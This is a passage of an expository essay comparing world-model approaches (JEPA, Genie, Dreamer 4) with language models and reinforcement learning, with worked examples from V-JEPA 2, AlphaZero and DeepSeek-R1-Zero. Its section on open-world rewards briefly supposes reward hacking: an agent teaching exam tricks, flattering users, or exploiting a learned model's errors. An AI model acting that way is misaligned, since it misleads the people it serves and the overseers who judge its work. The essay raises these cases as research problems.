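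A more basic problem is that bytes don't measure information. A child who stares at a blank wall for an hour receives 7.2 gigabytes by LeCun's count and learns almost nothing. Comparing compressed sizes is fairer. An LLM with Chinchilla's loss of 1.94 could compress text to about 2.8 bits per token, reducing the 60 TB to about 7 TB. Ordinary video software can compress watchable video to about 1 megabit per second, which would also reduce the child's 16,000 hours to about 7 TB. By this rough calculation, the child no longer has an advantage.

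LeCun answers that redundancy helps, because a network learns by predicting one part of its data from another, which is possible only if the parts are related. That is true, but the blank wall is about as redundant as data can be, and a network could learn little from it. How much a network can learn depends on how many different regularities the data contain, and neither total measures this.

People who are blind from birth also become generally intelligent without any of the 115 TB, so general intelligence doesn't require a huge quantity of visual data. But blind people do learn about space, weight and force through touch, hearing and their own movements, so the weaker claim that a mind needs some contact with the physical world may still be true.

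LeCun's own research makes the comparison harder to defend. His group at Meta trained V-JEPA 2 on over a million hours of video, more than 60 times as many hours as a four-year-old has been awake, yet the model is far less capable than the child. The video is low-resolution, and the model can't choose where to look or pick things up to see what happens. But these differences suggest that the child's advantage comes from something other than the amount of visual data, such as acting on the world, what evolution has built in, or a better way of learning.

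A better argument for LeCun's position is based on what training rewards. In *Why We Need World Models for AGI*, Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues (2026) point out that text is an incomplete record of events, and that different situations can produce the same words. "The cup fell" doesn't say how far it fell or whether it broke. Next-token training rewards a network for predicting the words but doesn't require it to keep a consistent account of the situation behind them. They accept that LLMs represent some of this structure but expect those representations to be fragile.

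Their experiment is less convincing. They invented a game called FLUX, with rules written in ordinary language, and turned the rules into a simulator. Agents that had trained in the simulator and could see the exact state of the game won about 79 per cent of the time, whereas LLMs working from text won 11 per cent. The comparison was uneven because the agents had practised the game. The simulator also came from the written rules, so the text contained everything the agents needed to know about how the game worked. The result is better evidence for giving a system an explicit record of the current state than for learning from video.

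### Predicting representations instead of pixels

A network could learn from video by predicting the next frame, as an LLM learns from text by predicting the next token. However, it could not give a probability to every possible frame, the way an LLM can for every token in its vocabulary. Even a small colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has about 10^473,000 possible versions. If the network must instead predict a single frame, and a leaf could blow left or right, the prediction with the smallest average error may be a blur halfway between the two.

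LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts a summary of the missing part of a scene instead of its pixels. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained theirs as follows:

1. The software divides a video clip into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels, each lasting two frames, and hides some of them.
2. A network called the encoder turns the visible blocks into lists of numbers, known as representations.
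3. A second copy of the encoder processes the whole clip, including the hidden blocks. Its representations of those blocks are the targets.
4. Another network, the predictor, receives the visible representations and the positions of the hidden blocks, and predicts the missing representations.
5. Training adjusts the encoder and the predictor to reduce the error,

|P(E(x), positions) − Ē(y)|

Here x is the visible part of the clip and y is the whole clip. E is the encoder, Ē is its second copy and P is the predictor.

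Because the targets are representations, the encoder can leave out details that the predictor cannot predict. For example, it can keep the path of a ball across a field and ignore the exact position of every blade of grass.

The same freedom creates a problem called collapse. If the encoder represented every clip as a row of zeros, the predictor could always output zeros and have no error, but the network would have learned nothing. A network that predicts pixels can't collapse this way, because its targets are the real pixels, which training can't change.

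V-JEPA 2 avoids collapse by limiting how the targets can change. Training never adjusts the second encoder to reduce the error, a restriction called a stop-gradient. Instead, the second encoder slowly follows the first. With typical numbers, each of its weights changes at every step like this:

new target weight = 0.999 × old target weight + 0.001 × encoder weight

The targets therefore can't quickly become easier to predict. This works well in practice, but it is a workaround, because encoding every input as a row of zeros would still give a perfect score.

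Other ways of preventing collapse penalise it directly. Contrastive methods train the encoder to give different clips different representations. VICReg, which Adrien Bardes, Jean Ponce and LeCun introduced in 2021, requires every number in the representation to vary from one example to the next, and penalises duplication between the numbers. In November 2025 Randall Balestriero and LeCun introduced LeJEPA, which pushes the representations towards a bell-shaped distribution that is equally wide in every direction. This penalises collapse because a collapsed encoder would put every example at a single point. LeJEPA needs neither the second encoder nor the stop-gradient, which makes JEPA training simpler and easier to analyse.

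### V-JEPA 2 and the robot arms

Assran and colleagues trained an encoder of up to a billion weights on 22 million videos and images, with no text. The encoder learned how scenes change but not what a robot's own movements would do. The researchers then froze it and trained a new predictor, with 300 million weights, on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm, including failed attempts. They gave the predictor no rewards or task descriptions. It learned to estimate the next representation from the current one, the arm's position and the arm's next movement.

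A person sets the robot a goal by giving it a picture of the desired result. The robot then plans by search:

1. It encodes the current camera image and the picture of the goal.
2. It generates 800 possible movements at random and predicts the representation that each would lead to.
3. It measures how far each prediction is from the representation of the goal.
4. It generates new movements similar to the best ones and repeats the process, for ten rounds in all.
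5. It makes the resulting movement, looks again and makes a new plan.

The method can also search for a sequence of several movements and compare the predicted final state with the goal.

Assran and colleagues tested this on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. They compared it with Octo, a model that learns by imitating recorded robot movements. Octo had trained on over a million recordings before they adapted it to the same type of arm. The table gives average success rates over ten trials of each task in each laboratory.

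| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% |

This is a good result for so little robot data. With only 20 trials, 16 successes are compatible with a true rate from about 56 to 94 per cent, but most of the gaps between the two models are too large to be luck.

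However, the researchers did much of the planning. For the pick-and-place tasks, they also supplied a picture of the arm gripping the object and another of the object near its destination, and they set how many movements the robot should spend on each stage. This help may be why the robot did better at picking up and placing a cup than at just grasping one. The researchers also tried several camera positions by hand until they found one that worked well.

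Longer plans are harder because prediction errors accumulate and, as in chess, the number of possible plans grows exponentially. Even when it planned only one movement at a time, the robot needed 16 seconds per movement, or nearly five minutes for a pick-and-place task of 18 movements.

V-JEPA 2 also predicted people's actions in cooking videos better than the previous best system, which used a language model and had 8 billion weights. Its top five predictions for the action that would begin one second later included the right one 39.7 per cent of the time, averaged over the kinds of action, compared with 27.6 per cent for the earlier system. So a system trained on video without text can make better short-term predictions of physical activity than a much larger one that uses a language model. V-JEPA 2 was less accurate when predicting further ahead.

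The team connected the encoder to an LLM so that the system could answer questions about videos. They also suggest stating the robot's goals in language, because people usually won't have a picture of the result they want. In such a system, the LLM would still handle instructions and general knowledge, and the JEPA would add physical predictions.

The experiments don't show how far JEPA would get with the budget of a leading LLM. Increasing the number of videos from 2 million to 22 million raised average accuracy on six recognition tests by only one point, though scores were already around 85 per cent, which left limited room for improvement. AMI's funding is a sign of confidence in LeCun's idea, not evidence that it works, but it should allow a larger test.

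### Genie and other generative world models

Generative world models do predict pixels. The best-known example is Google DeepMind's Genie. The first version, in 2024, learned from about 30,000 hours of platform-game video, with no record of which buttons the players had pressed. One part of the network compressed the change between consecutive frames into one of eight codes, and another learned to produce the next frame from the earlier frames and the code. The codes came to act like buttons, so a person could choose one and see the character move.

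Genie 3, from August 2025, creates an environment from a written description and lets the user move around in it at 24 frames a second. The environment stays consistent for a few minutes. An agent can also practise inside such a model, which connects world models with reinforcement learning.

LeCun objects that models that predict pixels use most of their capacity on details that don't matter for deciding what to do. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) similarly argues that a world model needs to capture only what is relevant to its purpose. But relevance depends on the task. A JEPA may drop a fine crack in a cup because it is hard to predict, even though the crack determines whether the cup will hold water. Predicting pixels makes such omissions less likely and also lets people see the model's mistakes. It doesn't guarantee correct physics, since a falling object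 can look convincing and still fall at the wrong speed.

Assran and colleagues compared the two approaches in one laboratory. They adapted Cosmos, Nvidia's video generator, to predict the results of a robot's movements, and used it with the same kind of search. With Cosmos, the robot reached the target position in 80 per cent of trials and grasped a box in 20 per cent, but it never grasped a cup or completed a pick-and-place task. V-JEPA 2 matched Cosmos at grasping the box and did better on every other task. Cosmos also took four minutes to plan each movement, even though its search considered only a tenth as many candidates in each round.

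This supports LeCun's claim that predicting representations is a more efficient way to plan. But it was one comparison, run by the developers of one of the two systems, and they knew of no earlier attempt to control a robot with Cosmos. A faster video generator could test more candidate movements and might do much better.

### Do language models already contain world models?

A survey by Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, repeats the common criticism that LLMs generally lack a persistent representation of the state of the world. Researchers can test whether a network has one by looking at its internal numbers.

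Kenneth Li and colleagues did this with Othello-GPT, a small GPT-style network trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. Its training data contained only lists of legal moves, not the rules or a picture of the board. The researchers trained a probe, a separate small network, to identify from Othello-GPT's internal numbers whether each square was empty, black or white. The probe misclassified 1.7 per cent of squares, compared with 26.2 per cent for the same method on an untrained network. The researchers then altered the internal numbers as if a disc had changed colour, and the predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. So the network represented the board and used that representation to predict moves.

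*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows how easily a program can make good predictions without a world model. Its simplest example is a version of Connect 4 with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which any column that isn't full is a legal move. A program that picks a column at random, without keeping track of the board, makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions because the columns are so rarely full.

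They therefore designed tests that look further ahead. If two routes through a city end at the same corner, a network with a correct map should allow the same onward journeys after both. If they end at different corners, the network should recognise journeys that are possible from only one of them.

Vafa and colleagues trained networks on sequences of turns from taxi journeys in Manhattan, using a map of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. The networks chose a legal turn nearly every time and often found the shortest route. But when the researchers reconstructed a map from the journeys that a network treated as possible, it contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. The networks also did much worse when detours forced them to change route. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the networks were very far from having learned the real street map.

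In September 2026 a second team, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, partly overturned that conclusion in *World Modeling in Transformers*. They examined the internal numbers of the best of these networks, which had trained on random walks through the city. From those numbers they could identify 99.6 per cent of the intersections, each with at least 90 per cent accuracy. When they altered the numbers to represent a neighbouring intersection, the network usually chose the correct turn from there. The network also represented the compass direction of the destination.

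The network had a good map, and most of its mistakes came from losing its place on it. It stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns, and on long journeys the signal for its current position becomes weak when it is far from the destination. It then confuses one intersection with another and chooses a turn that doesn't exist. When the researchers strengthened the correct signal, the share of journeys with an illegal turn fell from 8.5 to 2.7 per cent. Success with detours rose from 63 to 72 per cent, so the weak signal explains only part of the difficulty with detours.

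The original criticism still applies to the networks that learned from shortest routes, in which Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 13 to 17 per cent of intersections as reliably. The type of training data mattered more than the network's design, perhaps because random walks include turns that a sensible driver would not take. If the same is true of larger models, an LLM's world model may be poor wherever its training text describes only the usual way of doing things.

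In one comparison, Beckmann and colleagues examined a network that comes close to combining the two approaches. It had learned to predict its own next internal state as well as the next token, which resembles the way a JEPA learns. Their probe recovered 95 per cent of the street connections from this network, compared with 82 per cent from a network of the same size that had learned only from tokens. The two networks drove almost equally well. A company could add this kind of training to an LLM without replacing it.

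These networks are much simpler than commercial LLMs, and each had to learn only one small world with exact rules. In later experiments, an LLM acts as the world. An agent types an action such as "open the drawer", and the LLM must reply as the real environment would. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in text-based games, an online shop and a collection of software tools. Given three worked examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave exactly the right reply 77 per cent of the time in a household game. A much smaller model, with 7 billion weights, reached 99.9 per cent after training on recordings of the game. The same small model reached 79 per cent in the shop and 49 per cent with the software tools, where the replies were much more varied.

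Li and colleagues also checked whether the simulations stayed accurate over many steps. They had agents carry out tasks inside the simulation, then repeated the same actions in the real environment. In the household game, the repeated actions succeeded 96 per cent as often as agents that worked in the real environment from the start. In the shop, the figure was only 67 per cent.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a larger version. The team trained LLMs on more than 10 million recorded interactions with seven kinds of software environment, including Linux terminals and Android phones. The model reasons at length, then predicts the result of a command or a tap on the screen. Users can ask for rare, difficult conditions, such as a computer running out of disk space during an installation. The team reports that agents that practised in these simulations improved more than agents that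 trained only in real environments. This is the developers' own assessment, but it suggests that the simulations are accurate enough to be useful.

So LLMs can learn to predict the results of actions, which is what LeCun says a world model must do. But software suits LLMs unusually well, because its behaviour follows written code and most of its output is text. Even for the phones, the Qwen model received a text description of the screen instead of an image. None of these experiments tests whether an LLM can predict physical events, such as how a full cup will move when a robot's gripper slips, so LeCun could still be right about the physical world.

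### The theorem of Richens and colleagues

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that general agents must have some kind of world model. Their proof assumes an environment with a finite number of states and fixed rules, in which the agent can see the complete state and get from any state to any other. The agent receives goals of up to n steps, such as "fetch the key, then open the door". For every such goal, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, so δ is 0 for a perfect agent and 1 for one with no guaranteed ability.

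Let P be the true probability that a particular action leads from one state to another. The theorem says that someone who sees only how the agent acts when given different goals can estimate P with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For example, suppose P is 0.5 and the agent succeeds at least 90 per cent as often as the best possible agent, so δ is 0.1. If it can handle goals of 11 steps, the error is at most 0.24, which isn't very informative. With 101 steps the limit falls to 0.07, and with 1,001 steps to 0.02. An agent that is good at long tasks must therefore contain accurate information about its environment.

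The proof works by giving the agent a choice between two goals and inferring what it expects from its choice, much as one might learn a gambler's beliefs from the bets they accept. Suppose a door opens on some unknown fraction of attempts. The agent can aim for the door to open either at most 30 times in 100 attempts or more than 30 times. A competent agent will choose the more likely goal. If the threshold is then raised gradually, the point at which the agent changes its choice shows roughly how often the door opens.

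Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action does not need to contain a world model. This fits the Connect 4 example, which showed that legal next moves are poor evidence of knowledge of the board.

The main theorem has strict assumptions, and no real agent performs near-optimally on every goal. But in a small experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the researchers still recovered a fairly accurate model from agents that failed completely at some goals. A later paper, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the result to agents that can't see everything and to agents that handle a narrower range of goals.

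LeCun's supporters can use the theorem against anyone who hopes to build a general agent with no world model. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued for a similar approach, on the grounds that a machine can look at the world instead of modelling it. Richens and colleagues think their result also strengthens the case for designing the world model explicitly, since developers can't avoid the difficulty of learning one.

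But the theorem doesn't favour JEPA over LLMs, because it assumes only that the agent succeeds, however it learned. If an LLM trained on text could achieve goals that take many steps in the physical world, it would have to contain a world model, and LeCun would be wrong. If LLMs can't learn such a model from text, they will fail at those goals, and he would be right. The theorem also shows only that the information is present in the agent's behaviour, not that the agent uses it to plan.

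The theorem also applies to only one environment at a time. An LLM that could achieve every long goal in a text-based household game would have to contain an accurate model of that game, but it might still contain no information about how hard to grip a real cup.

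## Learning from trial and error instead of human text

Children learn by acting as well as by watching, but V-JEPA 2 learned almost entirely by watching. David Silver and Richard Sutton think AI systems should learn mostly from their own actions and the results of those actions. Silver led DeepMind's AlphaGo project, and Sutton invented several of the basic methods of reinforcement learning.

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that AI should learn from experience because developers have used up most of the human data that could improve a strong model, or soon will, and because human data can't contain discoveries nobody has made. A system that acts produces new data, which get harder as the system improves. Their example is AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs by people and then generated 100 million more.

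The first reason looks weaker now than it did in April 2025. Silver and Sutton wrote that progress from human data alone was "demonstrably slowing". That fits the flat stretch in OpenAI's record of next-token prediction loss, but the loss fell steeply the following year. The second reason is sound, though it doesn't show that human text is a bad place to begin.

Unlike a chatbot, their proposed agent would learn from one continuous stream of experience over months or years, carrying over what it learned. It would operate computers, sensors and laboratory equipment instead of only exchanging text with a user. It could also develop its own ways of thinking. They argue that an AI trained to imitate the reasoning of 300 years ago would have thought in Newton's terms and would have needed experiments to get any further.

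The most important change is to the reward. When experts judge cake recipes only by reading them, a system trained on their judgements can't discover a good recipe that they would reject. A report from someone who has eaten the cake is what Silver and Sutton call a grounded reward, because it measures a consequence of following the recipe. For a broader goal such as "improve my fitness", a network could combine heart rate, sleep and steps into one number, and feedback on the user's satisfaction would gradually change how it combined them.

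Learning from trial and error can include language models. Silver and Sutton count LLMs trained with reinforcement learning among the first signs of the new era, and their agent could use an LLM to choose or simulate its actions.

### Sutton's case against starting with an LLM

Sutton went further in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, arguing that LLMs are the wrong starting point. In his view, an agent with a goal can tell good actions from bad ones by their results, but an LLM has no goal in the outside world and only predicts what a person would say. According to *Richard Sutton*, a summary of the interview, he thinks LLMs have no ground truth for what they should say, and so have no basis for learning from experience.

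If a cake recipe on the internet lists ten times too much salt, a model lowers its loss during pretraining by predicting the wrong amount, and it gets no feedback from anyone who eats the cake. Sutton's description is accurate for a base model.

It is less accurate for a reasoning model. RL gives the model a goal, such as writing a program that passes its tests, and the test results are feedback that doesn't depend on what a person would have written. Sutton could reply that this feedback is narrow, and that the model stops learning when its developers freeze the weights. Both points are fair, but they are reasons to add more experience to an LLM. To show that an LLM is the wrong place to start, he needs evidence that systems end up worse if they begin with human data. The best such evidence comes from the board game Go.

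### How AlphaZero learns

In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. It had first learned to imitate moves from human games, then improved by playing itself. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, started with random weights and only the rules of Go. AlphaZero applied nearly the same method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

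The system has one network. For any position, the network gives a probability to each legal move and estimates the result of the game, v, on a scale from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win). Training repeats this loop:

1. The program explores possible continuations from the current position. Each simulation starts there and keeps choosing the move with the highest value of Q + cP√N / (1 + n), until it reaches a position the search hasn't seen.
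2. The network evaluates the new position. The program uses that estimate to update the average result, Q, of every move on the path.
3. After many simulations (1,600 in AlphaGo Zero), the program plays a move, favouring those the search tried most often.
4. The same network plays both sides until the game ends and the rules determine the result, z, which is +1 or −1.
5. Training adjusts the network so that its probabilities match the search's choices and its estimates match the results. The improved network then plays the next games.

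In the formula, P is the probability the network gives the move, n is the number of times the search has tried that move, and N is the total number of times it has tried any move from that position. The constant c sets how much the search explores.

For example, suppose a position has only two sensible moves and c is 1. The network gives the first move a probability of 0.6 and the second 0.4. After 100 simulations, the search has tried the first move 80 times, with an average result of 0.10, and the second move 20 times, with an average of 0.02. The first scores 0.10 + 0.6 × 10/81, or about 0.17. The second scores 0.02 + 0.4 × 10/21, or about 0.21. So the search tries the second move next, even though its results so far are worse, because it has explored that move less.

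If the search stopped after those 100 simulations, the targets for the two moves would be 0.8 and 0.2. Training would push the network's probabilities from 0.6 and 0.4 towards these numbers. Leaving out a small penalty on large weights, it reduces

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

where p is the network's probability for each move and π is the share of simulations in which the search chose it. The second part is the same kind of surprise that an LLM's pretraining reduces. The difference is that an LLM's target is the token a person wrote, while AlphaZero's target comes from its own search.

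The loop works because the network plays better with search than without it, so it always has a slightly stronger player to imitate. When the network catches up, the search gets stronger too.

After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, then beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. The second match is closer to a test of Sutton's claim, because Master used much the same learning method but started from human games, though the test isn't clean because Master also relied on board features designed by people. DeepMind also trained a network purely to imitate human experts. It predicted their moves better than the self-taught player did, but the self-taught player became stronger within a day of training.

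So human data was unnecessary in Go and may even have held the system back. But Go suits this method unusually well. Every game has a winner, even when both sides play at random, so the network gets useful feedback from the start. Self-play also supplies an opponent of the right strength. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so what AlphaZero learned from Go did not improve its chess.

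### Dreamer 4's practice in an imagined Minecraft

AlphaZero's search needs exact rules to work out the position after each move. The Dreamer systems instead learn a world model and practise inside it. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) tests the newest of them, Dreamer 4, on finding a diamond in the video game Minecraft. The player starts with nothing and has to collect wood, make tools, mine stone, smelt iron and make an iron pickaxe before digging for diamonds. An experienced person needs about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

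Dreamer 4 has 2 billion weights and learns in three stages:

1. One network learns to compress video frames into short lists of numbers. A second learns to predict the numbers for the next frame from the earlier frames and the player's actions. Their data are 2,541 hours of recorded play by paid contractors.
2. The second network also learns to predict what the contractors did in each of 20 tasks, such as collecting wood, and when they earned a reward for completing one.
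3. The agent practises in the world model. Starting from a recorded moment, it chooses an action, the model predicts what happens, and the reward predictor scores the result. RL makes actions more likely if they turned out better than expected, with a penalty for moving too far from the contractors' behaviour.

Dreamer 4 did not play the real game until the researchers tested it in 1,000 games, each an hour long. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90 per cent of them and an iron pickaxe in 29 per cent, and found diamonds in 0.7 per cent, or about seven games. It was the first agent to find diamonds without practising in the real game. An older OpenAI agent, which had learned from about 100 times as much video, rarely got further than making sticks.

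Hafner and colleagues also trained an agent to imitate the same recordings, starting from Gemma 3, a Google language model that also accepts images. This agent had far more pretraining than Dreamer 4, but made an iron pickaxe in only 11 per cent of games. It had no imagined practice, so a fairer comparison is with Dreamer 4 before the third stage, when it too had only imitated people. Dreamer 4 still did better. Learning to predict a world was therefore better preparation for acting in it than general knowledge from text and pictures, at least with this language model and this game.

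Dreamer 4 still depended on people. It learned from human play, and during the test the researchers gave it the sub-tasks in order, so it didn't have to work out that it needed wood before iron. An LLM would have learned this from game guides. Dreamer 4's predecessor, Dreamer 3, is closer to what Sutton wants. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that Dreamer 3 was the first system to find diamonds from scratch without human data. It needed up to 100 million steps, or about 58 days of continuous play at 20 steps a second.

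To test the new world model, a person tried to complete 16 tasks inside it, such as building a wall or riding a boat. The person completed 14, compared with five in the best earlier model. But the simulated world stays consistent for only 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change for no reason.

Dreamer 4 needs surprisingly few records of what the players pressed. With actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours, its accuracy improved by 85 or 100 per cent as much as it did with actions for all of them, depending on the measure. In another test, it had actions only from the game's ordinary landscapes, but still predicted fairly well what actions would do in two strange regions for which it had only video. This matters because video on the internet almost never comes with a record of the actions behind it. Hafner and colleagues hope to use such video to teach models about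 the wider world, but they haven't shown that yet.

### From games to the open world

Silver and Sutton admit that reinforcement learning agents mastered many games but "did not leap the gap" to reality. They attribute this to the difference between closed problems with one precise reward and open-ended problems with many vague rewards, though the reward is only part of the difficulty.

A Go program can read the winner from the board, but there is no measurement of whether a biography is good. Existing measurements can mislead. If an agent teaching Spanish is rewarded for the pupil's exam result, it may earn the most reward by teaching exam tricks. Adjusting the reward to the user's satisfaction helps only with faults the user notices, and it could also teach the agent to flatter.

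Games also provide perfect simulators that run very fast. If each of AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million games had taken an hour on a single real board, training would have lasted about 560 years. Medical treatments and factories can't run thousands of times faster than normal. A learned world model can, but an agent trained in it will learn to exploit its mistakes. If the model wrongly predicted that hitting a certain rock produced diamonds, the agent would learn to hit that rock. Dreamer 4's penalty for unusual behaviour probably limits this problem, because the model is most reliable when the agent acts like the people in its training data, but the penalty also limits how far the agent can improve on those people.

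Exploration is also harder, because RL can't reward behaviour that never occurs. If a task requires 20 correct choices in a row, with ten options for each, an agent choosing at random will succeed about once in 10²⁰ attempts. Rewarding partial progress would help, but someone has to know which steps to reward.

Even where an agent can explore, it needs many attempts to learn. Someone who played ten games of Go every day for 30 years would play about 110,000 games. AlphaGo Zero played about 45 times as many in three days. This is tolerable when each game takes very little time and few resources, but not when each attempt requires a robot, involves a patient or takes a year.

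### Why a pretrained model makes exploration possible

The leading AI companies deal with exploration by starting RL from a pretrained LLM. The best-documented early example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, applied RL directly to a base model that had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, without first showing it examples of good reasoning.

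Software gave rewards by fixed rules, for a correct answer or a working program and for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format. For each question, the model wrote a group of answers, and each answer's "advantage" was

A = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

Training made answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Suppose four of 16 answers are correct and earn 1 point, while the rest earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are wrong, they earn the same reward, so the model learns nothing about how to solve the problem.

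Pretraining matters because it makes correct answers common enough for the model to find by trial and error. On AIME 2024, a difficult competition for American school pupils, the model began with an average success rate of 15.6 per cent. On a question with that success rate, a group of 16 answers contains at least one correct answer 93 per cent of the time. A network with random weights and a vocabulary of about 130,000 tokens would almost never write a readable sentence, and would produce a particular ten-token answer about once in 10⁵¹ attempts. Training on human text had already narrowed the search to answers that looked like mathematics, and some of them were right.

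After thousands of RL steps, the model solved 71.0 per cent of the problems, or about 21 of 30, up from five. Taking its most common answer from many attempts raised the success rate to 86.7 per cent. Its reasoning grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it began to recheck earlier steps and try other methods without being instructed to. Its reasoning also mixed languages and was hard to read, so DeepSeek added some example reasoning and further training to make the released version, R1.

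Current models are far better at mathematics, but R1-Zero is still useful because DeepSeek published so much about how it worked. It doesn't show that reasoning can come from RL alone, because the pretraining data contained a lot of mathematics and code, and some web pages included answers written by OpenAI's models. As with OpenAI's base models, people dispute whether RL added new ability or drew out what was already there.

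DeepSeek also found that a smaller model, with 32 billion weights, learned more from R1's written answers than from its own RL. Guo and colleagues conclude that the reasoning patterns a larger base model finds are crucial. This fits the explanation above, since a weaker model produces good reasoning less often, which leaves RL less to reinforce.

Sutton's claim looks wrong for problems like these. Starting from human text made a hopeless search practical, whereas in Go the search was practical from the beginning. Sutton could still be right that a human starting point eventually limits a system, as it may have limited AlphaGo Master, but there is no sign of this yet in the mathematics of 2026.

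The combined route doesn't solve the problem of how to reward answers. DeepSeek avoided using another network to score R1-Zero's answers, because R1-Zero could learn to exploit that network's errors. For tasks such as writing, where no reliable rule can score the answer, DeepSeek relied on human examples and only a few hundred steps of RL. Guo and colleagues expect RL to surpass people wherever software can check the answer, and consider the other tasks an open problem.

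### What Ineffable Intelligence has shown

Silver has left Google DeepMind to test an approach that uses no human text. His London company, Ineffable Intelligence, aims to build a superintelligence that discovers the foundations of all knowledge for itself. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* reports that he considers LLMs fundamentally limited because they are built on human knowledge. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an announcement by Sequoia, one of his investors, describes the plan as "No pre-training. No imitation." The agent would learn everything, from basic movement to intellectual breakthroughs, in "a world built to teach it".

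This is a stronger position than the one Silver took with Sutton in 2025, when they welcomed RL on language models. It also means giving up the main solution to the exploration problem. The artificial world would have to provide easy tasks that lead gradually to hard ones, much as self-play does in Go, and be rich enough for the agent's skills to carry over to the real world.

The company raised $1.1 billion at a $5 billion valuation in April 2026, the largest first funding round ever in Europe, according to Kahn (2026) in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*. In June it chose Google Cloud to supply Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*. By September it had hired six people it calls cofounders, three of whom had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, a system that beat top players at the video game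 StarCraft II.

The company has enough money and staff to make a serious attempt, but that doesn't show that its method works. By late 2026 it appeared to have published no research results, which isn't evidence of failure because it was only about a year old and had secured its chips only in June.

Kahn groups Ineffable with Safe Superintelligence, Core Automation and other "neolabs", new companies that aim to build advanced AI, though they don't all take the same approach. Jerry Tworek, who founded Core Automation, helped develop OpenAI's reasoning models. According to The Decoder, his main complaint is that current models stop learning after training. He thinks a commercial company like OpenAI no longer has room for the basic research needed to change that.

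## Robots built on language models

Critics of LLMs expect them to fail most at physical skills, because a robot can't practise washing up millions of times the way AlphaZero practised Go. LeCun often says that no robot understands the physical world as well as a house cat. According to IT之家, he said in Seoul in October 2026 that a teenager learns to drive in a few hours, but nobody has built a car that can drive itself everywhere or a robot that can do a task without training for it.

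The comparison leaves out what the teenager already knows. By 16, a person has spent roughly 90,000 waking hours seeing, moving and handling things. A fairer comparison is with a robot that has already learned from a large amount of other data and then practices a new task for a few hours. Several companies now build such robots from language models.

### From words to movements

A vision-language-action model (VLA) starts as an LLM that also accepts images. Further training teaches it to turn camera images and an instruction into movements. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, describe a VLA from Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco start-up. It works as follows:

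1. The model receives the latest camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and an instruction such as "clean the kitchen".
2. It writes a more specific instruction, such as "pick up the plate".
3. A smaller network attached to the model, called the action expert, uses this instruction and the images to produce a short sequence of movements.
4. The robot makes the movements, and the process repeats with new images.

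As with video frames, predicting an average doesn't work: a robot that took the average of the routes to the left and right of a bottle would knock it over. The action expert avoids this with a method called flow matching. During training, software mixes each recorded movement, a, with random noise, ω:

mixture = τa + (1 − τ)ω

Here τ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the real movement). From the mixture, the images and the instruction, the network learns to predict a − ω, the change that leads from the noise to the movement. (Black and colleagues use the opposite sign.)

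Suppose a joint turned 10 degrees and the noise was −2. When τ is 0.25, the mixture is 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × (−2) = 1, and the correct prediction is 10 − (−2) = 12. To control a robot, the action expert starts from new noise and follows its predictions in ten small steps. With perfect predictions, ten steps of 1.2 would lead from −2 to 10. Some starting noise leads to the left-hand route past the bottle and some to the right-hand route, but little leads to the collision in between.

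Most of the training is still next-token prediction. In the first stage, the researchers encode movements as tokens, and the model learns them alongside text. They add the action expert only in a second, shorter stage.

### Tests in unfamiliar homes

π0.5 was meant to control two-armed robots on wheels, but only about 400 hours of its training data came from robots of that kind, working in about 100 homes. In the first stage of training, 97.6 per cent of the examples came from other sources, such as different robots and captioned images from the web.

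Black and colleagues then tested the model in three real homes that were not in its training data. In each home, it consistently succeeded at putting dishes in the sink, clothes in a laundry basket and objects in a drawer, tasks that often took two to five minutes. But the scores gave partial credit, so a robot that moved half the dishes would get about 50 per cent.

The model generally performed better in mock homes as the researchers increased the number of homes in its training data from 3 to 104. With 104, it did about as well as a model that had trained in the test homes themselves.

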